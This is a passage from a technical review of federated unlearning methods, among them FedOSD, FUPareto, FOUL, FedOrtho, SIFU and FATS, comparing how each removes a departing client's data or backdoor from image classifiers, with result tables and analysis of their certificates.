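| CIFAR-100, small convolutional | 37.47% | 36.31% | 37.81% | 14.39% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 39.68% | 26.84% | 40.93% | 0.92% | 0.81% |

SFU cut backdoor success to 0.21% or less in all five cases before recovery, but it protected accuracy unevenly. On CIFAR-100 with the small network, accuracy was 36.31% with SFU and 20.12% with ascent without projection. On CIFAR-10 with the same network, projection improved accuracy by only 0.27 points. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, SFU reduced accuracy by 31.52 points. Ascent without projection reduced it by only 2.54 points but left backdoor success at 65.98%.

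Projection seems to have helped more against reversion. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate after recovery was 26.47% and 81.06% on the two networks with unprojected ascent, compared with 2.18% and 3.12% with SFU.

Pan and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage when they tested SFU on Fashion-MNIST with one batch of data from each retained client. Accuracy after the forgetting step was 16.9% to 34.5%, and backdoor success returned to 38.6% to 56.3% during recovery. A single batch may have covered too few of the retained clients' inputs, and Pan and colleagues had trained their original models for 2,000 rounds instead of 100.

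The uploads are also a privacy problem, because the inputs to the first layer are the images themselves. Li and colleagues describe the random factors as a form of differential privacy, but multiplying an image by one number only makes it brighter or darker. Pan and colleagues point out that an attacker could easily recover the original data.

*Subspace Based Federated Unlearning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) revises the method to project updates orthogonally to the retained clients' gradient directions instead of their layer inputs. Each client does one round of local training and sends gradient information, as in ordinary federated learning. Clients no longer have to upload layer inputs, but the method now protects the retained clients only when the update steps are small.

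*FedCARE* uses synthetic data, rather than real retained data, as a proxy for the knowledge to protect. It generates this data from the trained model by model inversion, which searches for inputs that the model associates with each class. But the model also learned from the target client. If that client held most of the examples of a class, the synthetic data for the class could carry that client's influence, and the projection would then protect some of what the model should forget.

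### FedOSD

FedOSD, which Pan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, combines projection with a bounded forgetting loss and a guard against reversion. For an example whose correct class has probability $p$, its *unlearning cross-entropy* is

$$-\ln\left(1-\frac p2\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 1 and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0, so the target client can forget its data by ordinary gradient descent. The slope with respect to the model's raw score for the correct class is $p(1-p)/(2-p)$, which is about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%, 0.17 at 50% and 0.005 at 1%. Unlike gradient ascent, the new loss therefore produces only small updates once $p$ is low.

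Dividing $p$ by 2 keeps the first steps small. Without this division, the slope for a confident model would be close to 1 from the start, and the target client's gradient could be much larger than the retained clients' gradients. The loss still reaches its minimum only at a probability of zero. Its bound prevents runaway steps, but the server can't use it to determine when the model matches a retrained one.

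In each unlearning round, all clients train from the current model and return their updates, with the target client using the new loss. The server stacks the retained clients' gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$ and chooses the update $d$ that satisfies

$$Gd=0,\qquad \|d\|=\|g_u\|$$

and points as closely as possible along $-g_u$. This is the same as projecting $g_u$ against every retained client's gradient, reversing it and stretching it back to its original length. With nine retained clients, the main calculation involves only a 9-by-9 matrix, even if the model has millions of weights.

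In the strong-conflict example, stretching the remaining gradient, (0, 1), to about five times its length raises progress from 4% to 20% of the original, but it makes the second-order damage about 25 times larger.

The results for CIFAR-10 with one of ten clients leaving are below. Backdoor success was 0% in all three cases before recovery.

| Data | Retained accuracy, original | After unlearning | After recovery | Backdoor success after recovery | Backdoor success, retrained |
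|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes per client | 58.9% | 54.9% | 60.6% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| Five classes per client | 65.8% | 60.2% | 65.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| IID | 73.1% | 69.6% | 73.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

FedOSD lost 3.5 to 5.6 points of accuracy before recovery, and the backdoor hardly returned. Pan and colleagues also counted how many of the nine retained clients had gradients that conflicted with each update. On CIFAR-100 with very uneven data, projected gradient ascent conflicted with an average of 7.92 clients per round and ended with 9.0% retained accuracy, while FedOSD conflicted with none and ended with 36.9%.

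Avoiding conflict in every round did not protect all clients equally. With five classes per client on CIFAR-10, the retained clients' accuracies ranged from 43.3% to 80.3% after unlearning. None had been below 62.9% in the original model, so at least one client lost at least 19.6 points. Each update was orthogonal to that client's gradient, but the gradient describes the loss only near the current model. Recovery narrowed the range to between 62.7% and 68.9%.

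### Which parts of FedOSD matter

Pan and colleagues replaced parts of FedOSD one at a time. These are their CIFAR-10 results before recovery, with five classes per client.

| Version | Backdoor success | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full FedOSD | 0.0% | 60.2% |
| Gradient ascent instead of the bounded loss | 0.0% | 22.4% |
| Target client's gradient without projection | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| Random orthogonal direction that still aids forgetting | 0.9% | 56.6% |
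| Direction that lowers every client's loss | 33.1% | 69.7% |

The bounded loss made an even larger difference than the projection. Gradient ascent ruined the model even though its updates were still orthogonal to the retained clients' gradients, presumably because the steps were too large for a first-order guarantee to hold. In the last version, every update had to help all clients. Accuracy rose above the original 65.8%, but much of the backdoor remained.

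The guard against reversion works during recovery. Let $w_0$ be the original model and $w_t$ the current one. If a retained client's gradient $g_i$ satisfies

$$g_i\cdot(w_t-w_0)>0$$

then a step against $g_i$ would bring the model closer to the original. The client removes the part of its gradient that lies along $w_t-w_0$, restores the gradient's length and sends it to the server. Without this guard, backdoor success after recovery was 34.0% on CIFAR-10, 24.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 13.8% on CIFAR-100. With it, the rate was between 1.6% and 5.6%.

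A model can partly regain a backdoor even if it stays the same distance from the original model. In the earlier two-weight example, unguarded recovery restored half of the lost backdoor weight. With the guard and very small steps, the model moves along a circle around the original model (at $w=-3$, $v=5$) and ends near $w=-0.17$ and $v=2.17$. This restores about 29% of the lost weight.

### FUPareto

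Wang and colleagues argue that driving the correct class's probability to zero, as FedOSD's loss does, is more than forgetting requires. The loss in their method, FUPareto, stops once the correct class is no longer the model's top answer. If $z_c$ is the raw score for the correct class and $z_{\text{next}}$ is the highest score among the others, the loss is

$$\max(0,\ z_c-z_{\text{next}}-\delta)$$

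with $\delta=0.001$. Suppose a model gives a photograph scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, and cat is correct. The loss pushes the cat score down and the dog score up until they are almost level. If both end at about 4, the model still gives cat a probability of about 49%. As printed, the loss reaches zero while the correct class is still ahead by 0.001. The intended formula presumably adds $\delta$ instead of subtracting it.

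The server first looks for a *common descent direction*, which lowers the loss of every target and retained client. It finds the weighted average of their gradients with the shortest length:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \Big\|\sum_i\lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

For the gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 4), the weights are 7/8 and 1/8, and the weighted average is (0.5, 0.5). A small step of size $\eta$ against this average lowers both losses by $0.5\eta$. The gradients (1, 0) and (−4.9, 1) conflict more strongly, so their weighted average is only about (0.03, 0.16), and a step with the same $\eta$ lowers each loss by about $0.03\eta$.

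FUPareto also adds a fairness objective that favours low unlearning losses relative to the retained clients' losses. The server then tests step sizes, starting with a large one and halving it until every client's loss falls enough. Clients return only their loss values for these tests. If no step in the permitted range works, the server treats the model as having reached the Pareto frontier, where further forgetting must raise some retained client's loss.

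In the next round, the server leaves the frontier. It projects each target client's gradient against the retained clients' gradients, combines the results and takes a step that only has to lower the target clients' unlearning losses. The step also includes the gradient of a fairness objective, which is not projected in the printed equations, so the step may not be fully orthogonal to the retained clients' gradients. The server then looks for common descent directions again.

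In FedOSD's ablation, common descent alone left a backdoor success rate of 33.1%, which supports the case for leaving the frontier. But leaving it can also cause over-forgetting, as in the one-weight example.

In the ablation by Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier, three of ten clients left. The original CIFAR-10 model had 89.8% backdoor success and 60.6% retained accuracy.

| Version | Backdoor success | Retained accuracy |
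|---|---|---|
| Full FUPareto | 2.1% | 63.9% |
| No Pareto steps, only the target clients' gradients | 0.1% | 33.5% |
| No projection when leaving the frontier | 0.0% | 43.6% |
| Larger steps when leaving the frontier | 0.0% | 51.0% |
| FedOSD's forgetting loss | 0.1% | 60.8% |
| Loss that forces uniform outputs | 1.2% | 54.2% |

All the other versions forgot the backdoor slightly more thoroughly than the full method, but this had little benefit. Retrained models in the FedOSD tests had backdoor success rates of 0.9% to 4.7% on CIFAR-10, so the full method's 2.1% may already be as low as it should be. The other versions lost between 3.1 and 30.4 points of retained accuracy. Projection also limited the differences in accuracy, presumably between retained clients, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points for the full method and 19.3 without projection.

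The recovery stage looks for a common descent direction for the retained clients' losses and an anchor term based on the distance from the original model. Wang and colleagues say that this prevents reversion, but the anchor gradient they print, $(w_t-w_0)/\|w_t-w_0\|$, has the wrong sign, so descending it moves the model closer to the original. In the two-weight example, recovery would begin by moving $v$ straight back towards 5. The code may use the opposite sign, since the backdoor hardly returned in the experiments. When five of 20 clients left on CIFAR-100, backdoor success was 1.8% before recovery and 1.5% after, and retained accuracy stayed at 46.0%.

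### Wrong answers and membership inference

The choice of loss also affects what an attacker can infer. Wang and colleagues trained an attack to tell whether an example came from a target client. Its AUC was high for all five target clients before unlearning, and FUPareto brought it towards 0.5. When they replaced FUPareto's loss with FedOSD's, the AUC rose substantially. They think this is because FedOSD's loss gives the correct class unusually low scores, which make the forgotten examples stand out. Forcing uniform outputs is meant to avoid such scores, but it reduced accuracy more in the ablation.

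An AUC near 0.5 is encouraging but doesn't establish that FUPareto's model resembles a retrained one. FUPareto's loss stops when the two highest scores are almost equal, which could leave a different trace. An attacker who knows an example's correct label could check whether that label comes a close second. An attack that doesn't use this pattern might miss this trace.

Making a model misclassify a client's examples is a suitable aim if their labels are false, but a model retrained without an ordinary client's data would still classify many of that client's examples correctly. *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation* reports one test in which a retrained model scored 70.51% on clients it had never seen. If an unlearning method misclassified all of those examples, its predictions would differ from the retrained model's on at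 least 70.51% of them.

*Forgetting Through Transforming* reports that forgotten data tend to cluster within related categories that the retrained model still knows. If a federation forgets all its pictures of leopards, for example, the retrained model may group them with tigers. This supports moving the model's prediction for a forgotten example towards its second choice when the whole class has been removed. But if other clients still hold leopard pictures, the closest category is usually still leopards, so the prediction should stay the same.

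FUPareto's stopping rule suits the backdoor tests used to evaluate it well, but it is too strict for most ordinary data. For a client whose data resemble everyone else's, accuracy on unseen test images would be a better guide to when to stop.

### FOUL

FOUL, a method from CVPR 2026, tries to reduce conflict by changing how the model trains before any client asks to leave. The model has two encoders. One learns features that stay the same across clients, such as the shape of a dog, and the other learns features specific to a client or type of image, such as the texture of a sketch. Training makes the first encoder produce similar features for all images of a class and the second produce varied ones. It also requires a decoder to reconstruct each image from both sets of features.

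During unlearning, the server freezes the shared encoder and changes only the specific one. Retained and target clients all train normally and send their updates to that encoder. The server then calculates

$$g_{\text{FOUL}}=g_{\text{FL}}+\kappa\|g_{\text{FL}}\|\,\frac{g_R-g_F}{\|g_R-g_F\|}$$

where $g_{\text{FL}}$ is the ordinary average over all clients, and $g_R$ and $g_F$ are weighted sums of the retained and target clients' updates. The server chooses one weight per client, so it needs no data of its own. Nguyen, Wanasekara and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation and Expression*, describe the aim as pulling the retained gradients together and pushing the target gradients away from them. Unlike projection, the formula does not guarantee that an update is orthogonal to each retained gradient. The supplementary material reports the best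 results with $\kappa=0.5$, at which the correction can turn the average update by at most 30 degrees.

The tests used 20 clients, five for each of four image domains, and all five clients from one domain left. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife pictures from cameras in different places.

| Dataset and model | Forgetting accuracy | Retained accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership inference score |
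|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, retrained | 70.51% | 82.84% | 77.45% | 50.02% |
| PACS, FOUL | 70.97% | 92.33% | 76.43% | 51.93% |
| TerraIncognita, retrained | 30.64% | 42.41% | 38.94% | 50.71% |
| TerraIncognita, FOUL | 29.92% | 42.13% | 39.16% | 57.11% |

FOUL's forgetting accuracy is within a point of the retrained model's on both datasets. This comparison uses clients with correct labels, unlike a backdoor test. On PACS, FOUL's retained accuracy is 9.49 points higher than the retrained model's (the paper gives the difference as 14.49), but its test accuracy is 1.02 points lower, so the higher retained accuracy may reflect a closer fit to the retained clients' own images. FOUL also uses a different training procedure, so a fairer reference would be a FOUL model trained without the departing clients.

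Each round of unlearning transfers 16.02 megabytes, compared with 42.73 for the full model. FOUL reached its best forgetting accuracy on PACS in fewer than 50 rounds, while retraining took 75. The paper measures speed by *time-to-forget*, the average fall in forgetting accuracy per round, but over-forgetting can inflate this measure.

Freezing the shared encoder preserves accuracy, but that encoder has already learned from the target clients, and unlearning does not remove whatever influence they had on it. If the classifier uses only the shared features, as the equations state, changing the other encoder could not affect the model's answers. The code presumably connects that encoder to the answers in some way that the equations leave out.

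### FedOrtho

FedOrtho also prepares the model in advance. Its name refers to orthogonal filters, the small sets of weights that detect patterns in an image, and not to orthogonal gradients. Gong, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*, developed the approach for models trained on pooled data. They add a penalty during training that makes filters different from one another:

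$$\|WW^{\top}-I\|_F$$

Each row of $W$ contains one filter's weights, and the penalty is zero when all filters are at right angles to each other and have a length of one. To forget a class, the method finds the filters that respond much more strongly to that class than to other classes and shrinks their weights, reducing the most specific filters the most. If four filters qualify and the minimum reduction is 10%, the method shrinks their weights by 75%, 50%, 25% and 10%.

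*FedOrtho* (2026), published in the CVPR Findings track, extends this to federated learning and adds training on the retained clients after the shrinking. Its experiments used CIFAR-100 with 100 clients, ten of which trained in each of 1,000 rounds. These are the results for forgetting one client.

| Data and model | Forgetting accuracy | Retained accuracy | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|
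| IID, retrained | 34.40% | 48.25% | 86.40% |
| IID, FedOrtho | 26.53% | 46.89% | 55.06% |
| Alpha of 0.6, retrained | 36.80% | 46.72% | 89.00% |
| Alpha of 0.6, FedOrtho | 33.06% | 44.92% | 57.33% |
| Alpha of 0.3, retrained | 33.20% | 43.88% | 90.47% |
| Alpha of 0.3, FedOrtho | 31.06% | 41.57% | 69.80% |

FedOrtho loses only 1.36 to 2.31 points of retained accuracy, but its forgetting accuracy is 2.14 to 7.87 points below the retrained model's. *FedOrtho* treats lower values as better, although they suggest over-forgetting. The gap from the retrained model is largest with IID data, where a client's images are least distinctive and the method may have to shrink filters that all clients use.

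The membership scores are hard to interpret. The retrained model was trained without the client's data but still scores between 86% and 90%, so the test must be measuring something other than membership. FedOrtho's lower scores make it less like the retrained model. In the IID setting, a retrained model should be about as accurate on the departed client's images as on other unseen images, but its accuracy on the client's images is 13.85 points lower, which suggests that the two accuracies were measured under different conditions.

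### What retained clients must provide

These methods differ in how much they ask of the retained clients, and two of them must be in place before the original training.

| Method | Information from retained clients | Special original training |
|---|---|---|
| SFU, 2023 version | Layer inputs for a sample of each client's data | No |
| SFU, 2026 version | Gradient information from one round of local training | No |
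| FedCARE | No real data for the projection, which uses synthetic data | No |
| FedOSD | A separate update from each client in every unlearning round | No |
| FUPareto | Separate gradients in every round, plus losses for several step sizes | No |
| FOUL | Separate updates to one encoder in every round | Yes |
| FedOrtho | Filter responses on retained data, then further training | Yes |

FedOSD, FUPareto and FOUL also need the target client to keep training during unlearning, so a client that leaves immediately can't use them. Unlearning took up to 100 rounds in the FedOSD and FUPareto tests.

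Using each client's update separately also conflicts with secure aggregation, which uses encryption so that the server sees only the sum of the updates. The server could still make its update orthogonal to the average retained gradient, but that wouldn't protect each client individually. Offline clients get no direct protection either. If ten of 100 clients respond in a round, the server can make its update orthogonal to those ten clients' gradients, but the other 90 are protected only to the extent that their data is similar.

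## Exact and certified unlearning

With the methods described so far, only tests run after unlearning show how much the model has forgotten. Exact and certified methods set in advance how completely it must forget. Exact methods must match the retrained model's distribution, while certified methods may deviate from it by a stated margin. Either guarantee requires adding noise to the parameters, restricting the original training, or having the retained clients repeat training rounds.

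### The epsilon-delta definition

Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2024), in *SIFU*, use the standard definition of certified unlearning. Let $U$ be the unlearned model, and let $R$ be the model that the same procedure, including its noise, would give if the target client had never taken part. The procedure achieves $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(U\in S)\le e^{\epsilon}P(R\in S)+\delta$$

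$$P(R\in S)\le e^{\epsilon}P(U\in S)+\delta$$

The set $S$ represents any test an observer might run on the parameters. For every test, the chance of a positive result must be almost the same for both models. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

Without randomness, the definition holds only if the two models are equal. In the one-weight example, the original model's weight is 1.4 and the retrained model's is 1, so an observer can tell them apart by checking whether the weight is above 1.2. Adding the same kind of random noise to both makes their possible values overlap. The reference for a certificate is therefore often a noisy version of the retrained model, which may be less accurate than the model without noise.

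### How much noise a certificate needs

If the two models are at most a distance $\Delta$ apart before the noise, the usual choice is Gaussian noise on every parameter with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

Suppose a server leaves the one-weight model at 1.4 and only adds noise. The distance is 0.4, and with $\delta=0.01$ the square root is about 3.11.

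| Distance before noise | $\epsilon$ | $\sigma$ | Expected retained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.24 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.49 | 3.17 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Halving $\epsilon$ doubles the noise, which quadruples its contribution to the loss. Halving $\delta$ would raise the noise by only 7%. In the last row, the server first moves the weight to 1.04, so it needs only a tenth of the noise. This is why certified methods first remove as much of the client's influence as they can, then use noise to hide the rest.

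Noise does more damage in large models because it is added independently to every parameter. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the length of the noise vector is about 10,400 times the distance it has to hide. Recovery training can repair some of the damage. It doesn't weaken the certificate as long as it uses only the retained clients' data, because further processing can't recover information that the noise has hidden.

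### SIFU

SIFU hides a client's influence by returning to an earlier model, from before that influence grew too large, and adding noise there. During ordinary federated averaging, the server calculates how much each round's average would have changed without client $c$. It adds these changes up to get a bound on the client's influence after $n$ rounds:

$$\Psi(n,c)=\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}B^{(n-s-1)K}\,\Delta_c(w_s)$$

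Here $\Delta_c(w_s)$ is the change in round $s$, $K$ is the number of local training steps per round, and $B$ describes how later training shrinks or enlarges an earlier difference. When a client leaves, the server takes the following steps.

1. It turns the chosen $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and noise level into an influence budget, $\Psi^\star=\epsilon\sigma/\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$.
2. It goes back to the last model for which the client's $\Psi$ was within the budget.
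3. It adds the noise to that model.
4. The retained clients train from there.

In the three-client example, the third client shifts every round's average by 0.725. After ten rounds, the actual distance between the models trained with and without it is 1.45, but the bound on that distance depends on what the server can assume about the loss.

| Assumption about the loss | $B$ in the example | Bound after ten rounds |
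|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex (curves upwards by at least a fixed amount) | 0.75 | 2.74 |
| Convex | 1 | 7.25 |
| Smooth, possibly non-convex | 1.5 | 82.2 |

With $B=1$, $\epsilon=1$, $\delta=0.01$ and noise of 5, the budget is 1.61, so the server returns to the model after round two. Halving $\epsilon$ without changing the noise halves the budget, and the server has to return to round one. A stricter certificate therefore requires adding more noise or repeating more rounds.

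The server keeps one old model per client and a running total of that client's influence. This takes about 2.9 gigabytes of storage for 64 clients and a ResNet-18, compared with 54 for FedEraser in the earlier calculation. Clients who don't want to reveal their updates can calculate their own influence. SIFU also handles successive requests, updating each client's total to include the changes from retraining.

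Fraboni and colleagues tested SIFU on five image datasets with 100 clients. In one experiment, 30 clients with marked images left in three groups of ten, and the others trained until accuracy on the retained data reached a fixed level, such as 90% on CIFAR-10. Every method that reached the target therefore had about the same retained accuracy, and the methods differed in how many rounds they needed. They report that SIFU was 52% faster than retraining on average, while FedEraser needed 12% more rounds than retraining. SIFU's accuracy on the forgotten clients' data was slightly higher than the retrained model's, which they attribute to the margin that the certificate allows. When they added noise to the final model without returning to an earlier one, it never reached the target accuracy.

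The certificate in these tests is weak. Fraboni and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 10 and $\delta$ to 0.01. If a client's influence reached the full budget, an observer who knew both noise-free models could tell the noisy ones apart about 95% of the time before further training, compared with 56% at $\epsilon=1$. The standard proof of the noise formula covers only $\epsilon$ below 1. At $\epsilon=10$, the noise it prescribes gives a $\delta$ of about 0.04, four times the stated value.

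They also used $B=1$ for neural networks, although their theorem requires a value above 1 for non-convex losses. They justified this by measuring the actual distance between models trained with and without a client, which stayed below the bound in every setting they tried. This evidence is useful, but it means the certificate for neural networks rests on experiments rather than proof. With the proven value of $B$, the bound could grow exponentially with the number of rounds, and the server would have to roll back almost to the start of training.

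### FedRecovery

*FedRecovery* (2023) introduced a method that corrects the finished model instead of returning to an earlier one. As *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes it, the server subtracts a weighted sum of gradient residuals, which measure how much the target client changed each round's update. It then adds Gaussian noise to hide the remaining difference from a retrained model.

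The weights are meant to avoid the error caused by subtracting stored updates in full. In the three-client example, the residual is 0.725 in each of ten rounds, and subtracting all ten in full takes the model from 4.20 to −3.05. If each residual is weighted half as much as the next round's, the total subtracted is 1.45 and the model ends at 2.75, the same value as retraining. These weights work because each round of training in the example halves the differences left by earlier rounds. Nobody knows the exact weights for a deep network, so the noise has to cover a larger error.

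FedRecovery needs no convexity assumption, according to *Paper Deep Dive* (2025), a reader's summary of the method. It is also very fast because no client has to retrain. But without retraining, nothing restores the accuracy lost in unlearning, and in Nguyen and Pham's CIFAR-100 test the model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

### FATS

FATS avoids noise by making it likely that a client never influenced the model at all. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning*, based it on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set:

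$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_S|P(S)-Q(S)|$$

A training procedure is $\rho$-stable if removing one client changes the distribution of its results by at most $\rho$ in this distance. With such a procedure, leaving the original model unchanged would meet the certificate with $\epsilon=0$ and $\delta=\rho$. FATS makes the result exact by repeating training in the cases that account for the difference between the distributions with and without the client.

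1. In each round, the server randomly draws a few clients, and each trains on small random batches of its data. The server and clients record these choices and the models.
2. When a client leaves, the server looks for the first round in which it took part.
3. If there is none, the server keeps the model. Otherwise, it repeats the training from that round without the client.

For clients, the stability setting is

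$$\rho_C=\frac{\text{clients drawn per round}\times\text{rounds}}{\text{number of clients}}$$

With 100 clients, five draws per round and ten rounds, $\rho_C$ is 0.5. The chance that a particular client took part is about 39%, so most single departures require no retraining. Tao and colleagues prove that the chance of any retraining is at most $\rho_C$ times the number of requests. If ten of the 100 clients leave together, though, the chance that at least one took part is 99.5%.

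Training must be very short to be this stable. Nguyen and Pham's original training drew 16 of 64 clients in each of 150 rounds, which gives a $\rho_C$ of 37.5. Lowering $\rho_C$ to 0.5 would leave only two rounds. The setting for single examples, $\rho_S$, is the number of examples processed during training divided by the number in the federation. A value below 1 therefore means less than one full pass over the data.

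Tao and colleagues' bound on the average squared gradient, which should be near zero after successful training, shows what this costs. The bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho_S\,M\,N}}$$

for $M$ clients with $N$ examples each. Cutting $\rho_S$ to a quarter doubles the bound, and longer training with the same $\rho_S$ can't remove this term. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy ranged from roughly 66% to 76% as $\rho_S$ varied between 0.125 and 1. It ranged from roughly 69% to 73% as $\rho_C$ varied between 0.33 and 1, although $\rho_C$ doesn't appear in the main term of the bound.

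Across six datasets, FATS matched the accuracy of ordinary federated averaging before unlearning, and did better on FEMNIST (handwritten characters) and Shakespeare (text prediction). The two CIFAR tests started from a network already trained on a large image collection, which probably made light training easier. When FATS removed 5 or 10 clients or examples at once, accuracy fell less and recovered sooner than with retraining. Tao and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack on the final models.

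| Dataset | Attack accuracy, retrained | Attack accuracy, FATS |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.10% | 50.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 47.85% | 48.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.04% | 49.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.34% | 48.61% |
| FEMNIST | 50.14% | 53.30% |
| Shakespeare | 49.68% | 49.35% |

FATS's scores are close to the retrained model's except on FEMNIST, where its score also varied by 2.34 points between runs. Without scores from before unlearning to compare them with, they are weak evidence of forgetting. The proof of exactness is stronger evidence because it relies only on how the server samples clients and how the clients sample examples.

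### Reusing updates that a deleted example affected

FATS has to repeat everything after the first affected step. In *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026) reduce this work for requests to delete single examples. In their method, clients estimate gradients by comparing the loss at two nearby points, which saves memory and communication. One version of the method adds noise to every update.

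When an example is deleted, the client replaces it in the affected batch and recalculates the update without noise. Suppose the noiseless update changes from 0 to 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the recorded noisy update was −0.5. That value is 0.69 times as likely under the new batch as under the old one, so the client keeps it with a probability of 69%. Otherwise, the client mirrors it around the midpoint of 0.25, which gives 1.0, and resumes training from there. The resulting update has exactly the distribution that training without the example would have given.

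The noisy version took 12.4% less time than retraining on CIFAR-10 and 56.1% less when fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter language model. The version without noise took 2.2% and 22.5% less time, respectively. Noise usually lowered the language models' scores, but its effect on image accuracy was mixed.

The restricted training method seems to reduce accuracy much more than the noise does. On CIFAR-10, the original models reached only about 19% to 21% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Yin and colleagues report that the noise-free version came within 2.77 points of retraining on all four image datasets, but the retrained models used the same restricted method. An exact guarantee ensures that a model is as good as one retrained with the chosen procedure, which may itself be poor. Yin and colleagues' proof for repeated requests also assumes that people don't use earlier models to choose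 what to delete.

### Sharding

Sharding limits a client's influence by splitting clients into groups, or shards, that train separately. If 64 clients form eight equal groups and one client leaves, only the other seven in its group have to retrain. The system can combine the groups' predictions into one answer.

Retraining takes less computation with smaller groups, but each model has less data. With eight groups, each model trains on an eighth of the examples, which makes the data-related term in Allouah and colleagues' bound about eight times as large. Combining the models' predictions can recover some of the lost accuracy, but it helps less with non-IID data, where a group may have no examples of some classes and its model can't learn to identify them.

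*FedShard* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) merges groups of clients in stages until one model has trained on everyone's data. With eight clients and pairwise merging, a client trains in a group of two, then four, then all eight. If that client leaves, the server retrains only those three groups and reuses saved models for the others. The last stage still involves every remaining client, which limits the savings. For 512 clients and nine stages, the paper's formula predicts a 4.5-fold speed-up over full retraining, and the measured speed-up on CIFAR-10 was 4.0.

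In a CIFAR-10 test with 32 clients, Wen and colleagues found that the models' accuracy collapsed after each merger when they combined groups without any special rule. Merging groups whose updates pointed in different directions raised the final accuracy to 56.3%. Also giving groups with similar clients more training rounds raised it to 64.14%, compared with 62.92% for ordinary federated averaging.

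These two rules complicate the claim that FedShard is exact. Under them, the clients' updates determine who trains together and for how long, and the unlearning algorithm reuses those decisions. The target client can therefore still affect the final model through those decisions, even if no remaining update used its data. To be fully exact, the server would have to make them again without that client.

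Wen and colleagues also measure how fairly the loss of accuracy falls on clients. For each client, $x$ is its drop in accuracy and $y$ is how different its data are from those of the most similar retained client, both rescaled to lie between about 0 and 1. The measure $M_p$ is the average over all clients of

$$(x+y)\left(\frac1x+\frac1y\right)$$

This is lowest, at 4, when $x$ and $y$ are equal. A client with $x=0.8$ and $y=0.2$ scores 6.25 because it loses a lot of accuracy although others hold similar data. $M_p$ thus rewards losses that match how unusual each client's data are, rather than equal losses. If the rescaling is separate for each method, it also hides the size of the damage, because drops of 1 to 5 points look the same as drops of 41 to 45.

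A second measure, $M_e$, is high when clients' departures require very different amounts of computation, after allowing for how much each contributed. These results are for CIFAR-10 with 512 clients and very uneven data.

| Method | Average seconds to unlearn | $M_p$ | $M_e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 13,459 | 6.35 | 75.64 |
| FATS | 8,404 | 6.67 | 1,081.73 |
| FedShard | 3,361 | 6.08 | 10.9 |
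| FedEraser | 4,167 | 9.78 | 41.32 |
| FedRecovery | 17 | 19.06 | 35.92 |

The three retraining-based methods are about equally fair in how they distribute accuracy losses. The work needed to remove a client varies by far the most with FATS, because a client that never took part requires none, while one that took part in the first round requires a complete rerun. FedRecovery is about 775 times as fast as retraining but distributes accuracy losses the least fairly.

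### Guarantees for deep networks

Exact methods are easier to use with deep networks than certified methods because they don't need to bound how far a client moved the parameters. FATS assumes a smooth loss for its convergence bound, but its exactness doesn't depend on the loss. Ng and colleagues also describe Exact-Fun, which makes training stable by quantisation, or rounding. For example, if a client's data change a value from 1.41 to 1.43, rounding to one decimal place gives 1.4 either way.

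Certified methods often require convex losses. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, study clients that exchange models directly, without a server. The departing data's owner estimates how the best parameters would change without the data, using the slope and curvature of the loss, and sends this correction to the others with noise. The noise is proportional to

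$$\frac{m^2}{\lambda^3 n^2}$$

where the client deletes $m$ of its $n$ examples and $\lambda$ is the least curvature of the loss. Deleting twice as many examples requires four times the noise, and halving the curvature requires eight times as much. A deep network's loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, so no positive $\lambda$ exists and the proof doesn't apply. The proof also has a gap, because it averages independent noise from $N$ clients without allowing for the fact that this makes the noise $\sqrt N$ times smaller.

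Wu and colleagues removed 10% of each client's data and compared their method with retraining. With logistic regression on MNIST, which has a convex loss, their method matched or exceeded the retrained model's test accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 3.7 to 4.4 points lower than the retrained model's on IID data and 6.6 to 7.4 points lower on non-IID data. The method took up to 97% less time than retraining, but the ResNet-18 results are not certified.

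Proofs for non-convex losses often need a smoothness constant, which limits how quickly the gradient can change. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this constant is hard to calculate for modern networks, and that one earlier method needs noise that grows exponentially with it. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning research, describes newer methods that avoid strict smoothness assumptions by combining noisy fine-tuning with modified gradients. These methods could in principle provide certificates for federated networks, but researchers would still have to show that each one leaves a useful model after adding noise.

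| Method | Guarantee | Losses that the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| SIFU | Certified, for clients | Smooth losses, but the network tests used an unproven constant |
| FedRecovery | Certified, for clients | No convexity required |
| FATS | Exact, for clients or examples | Any loss |
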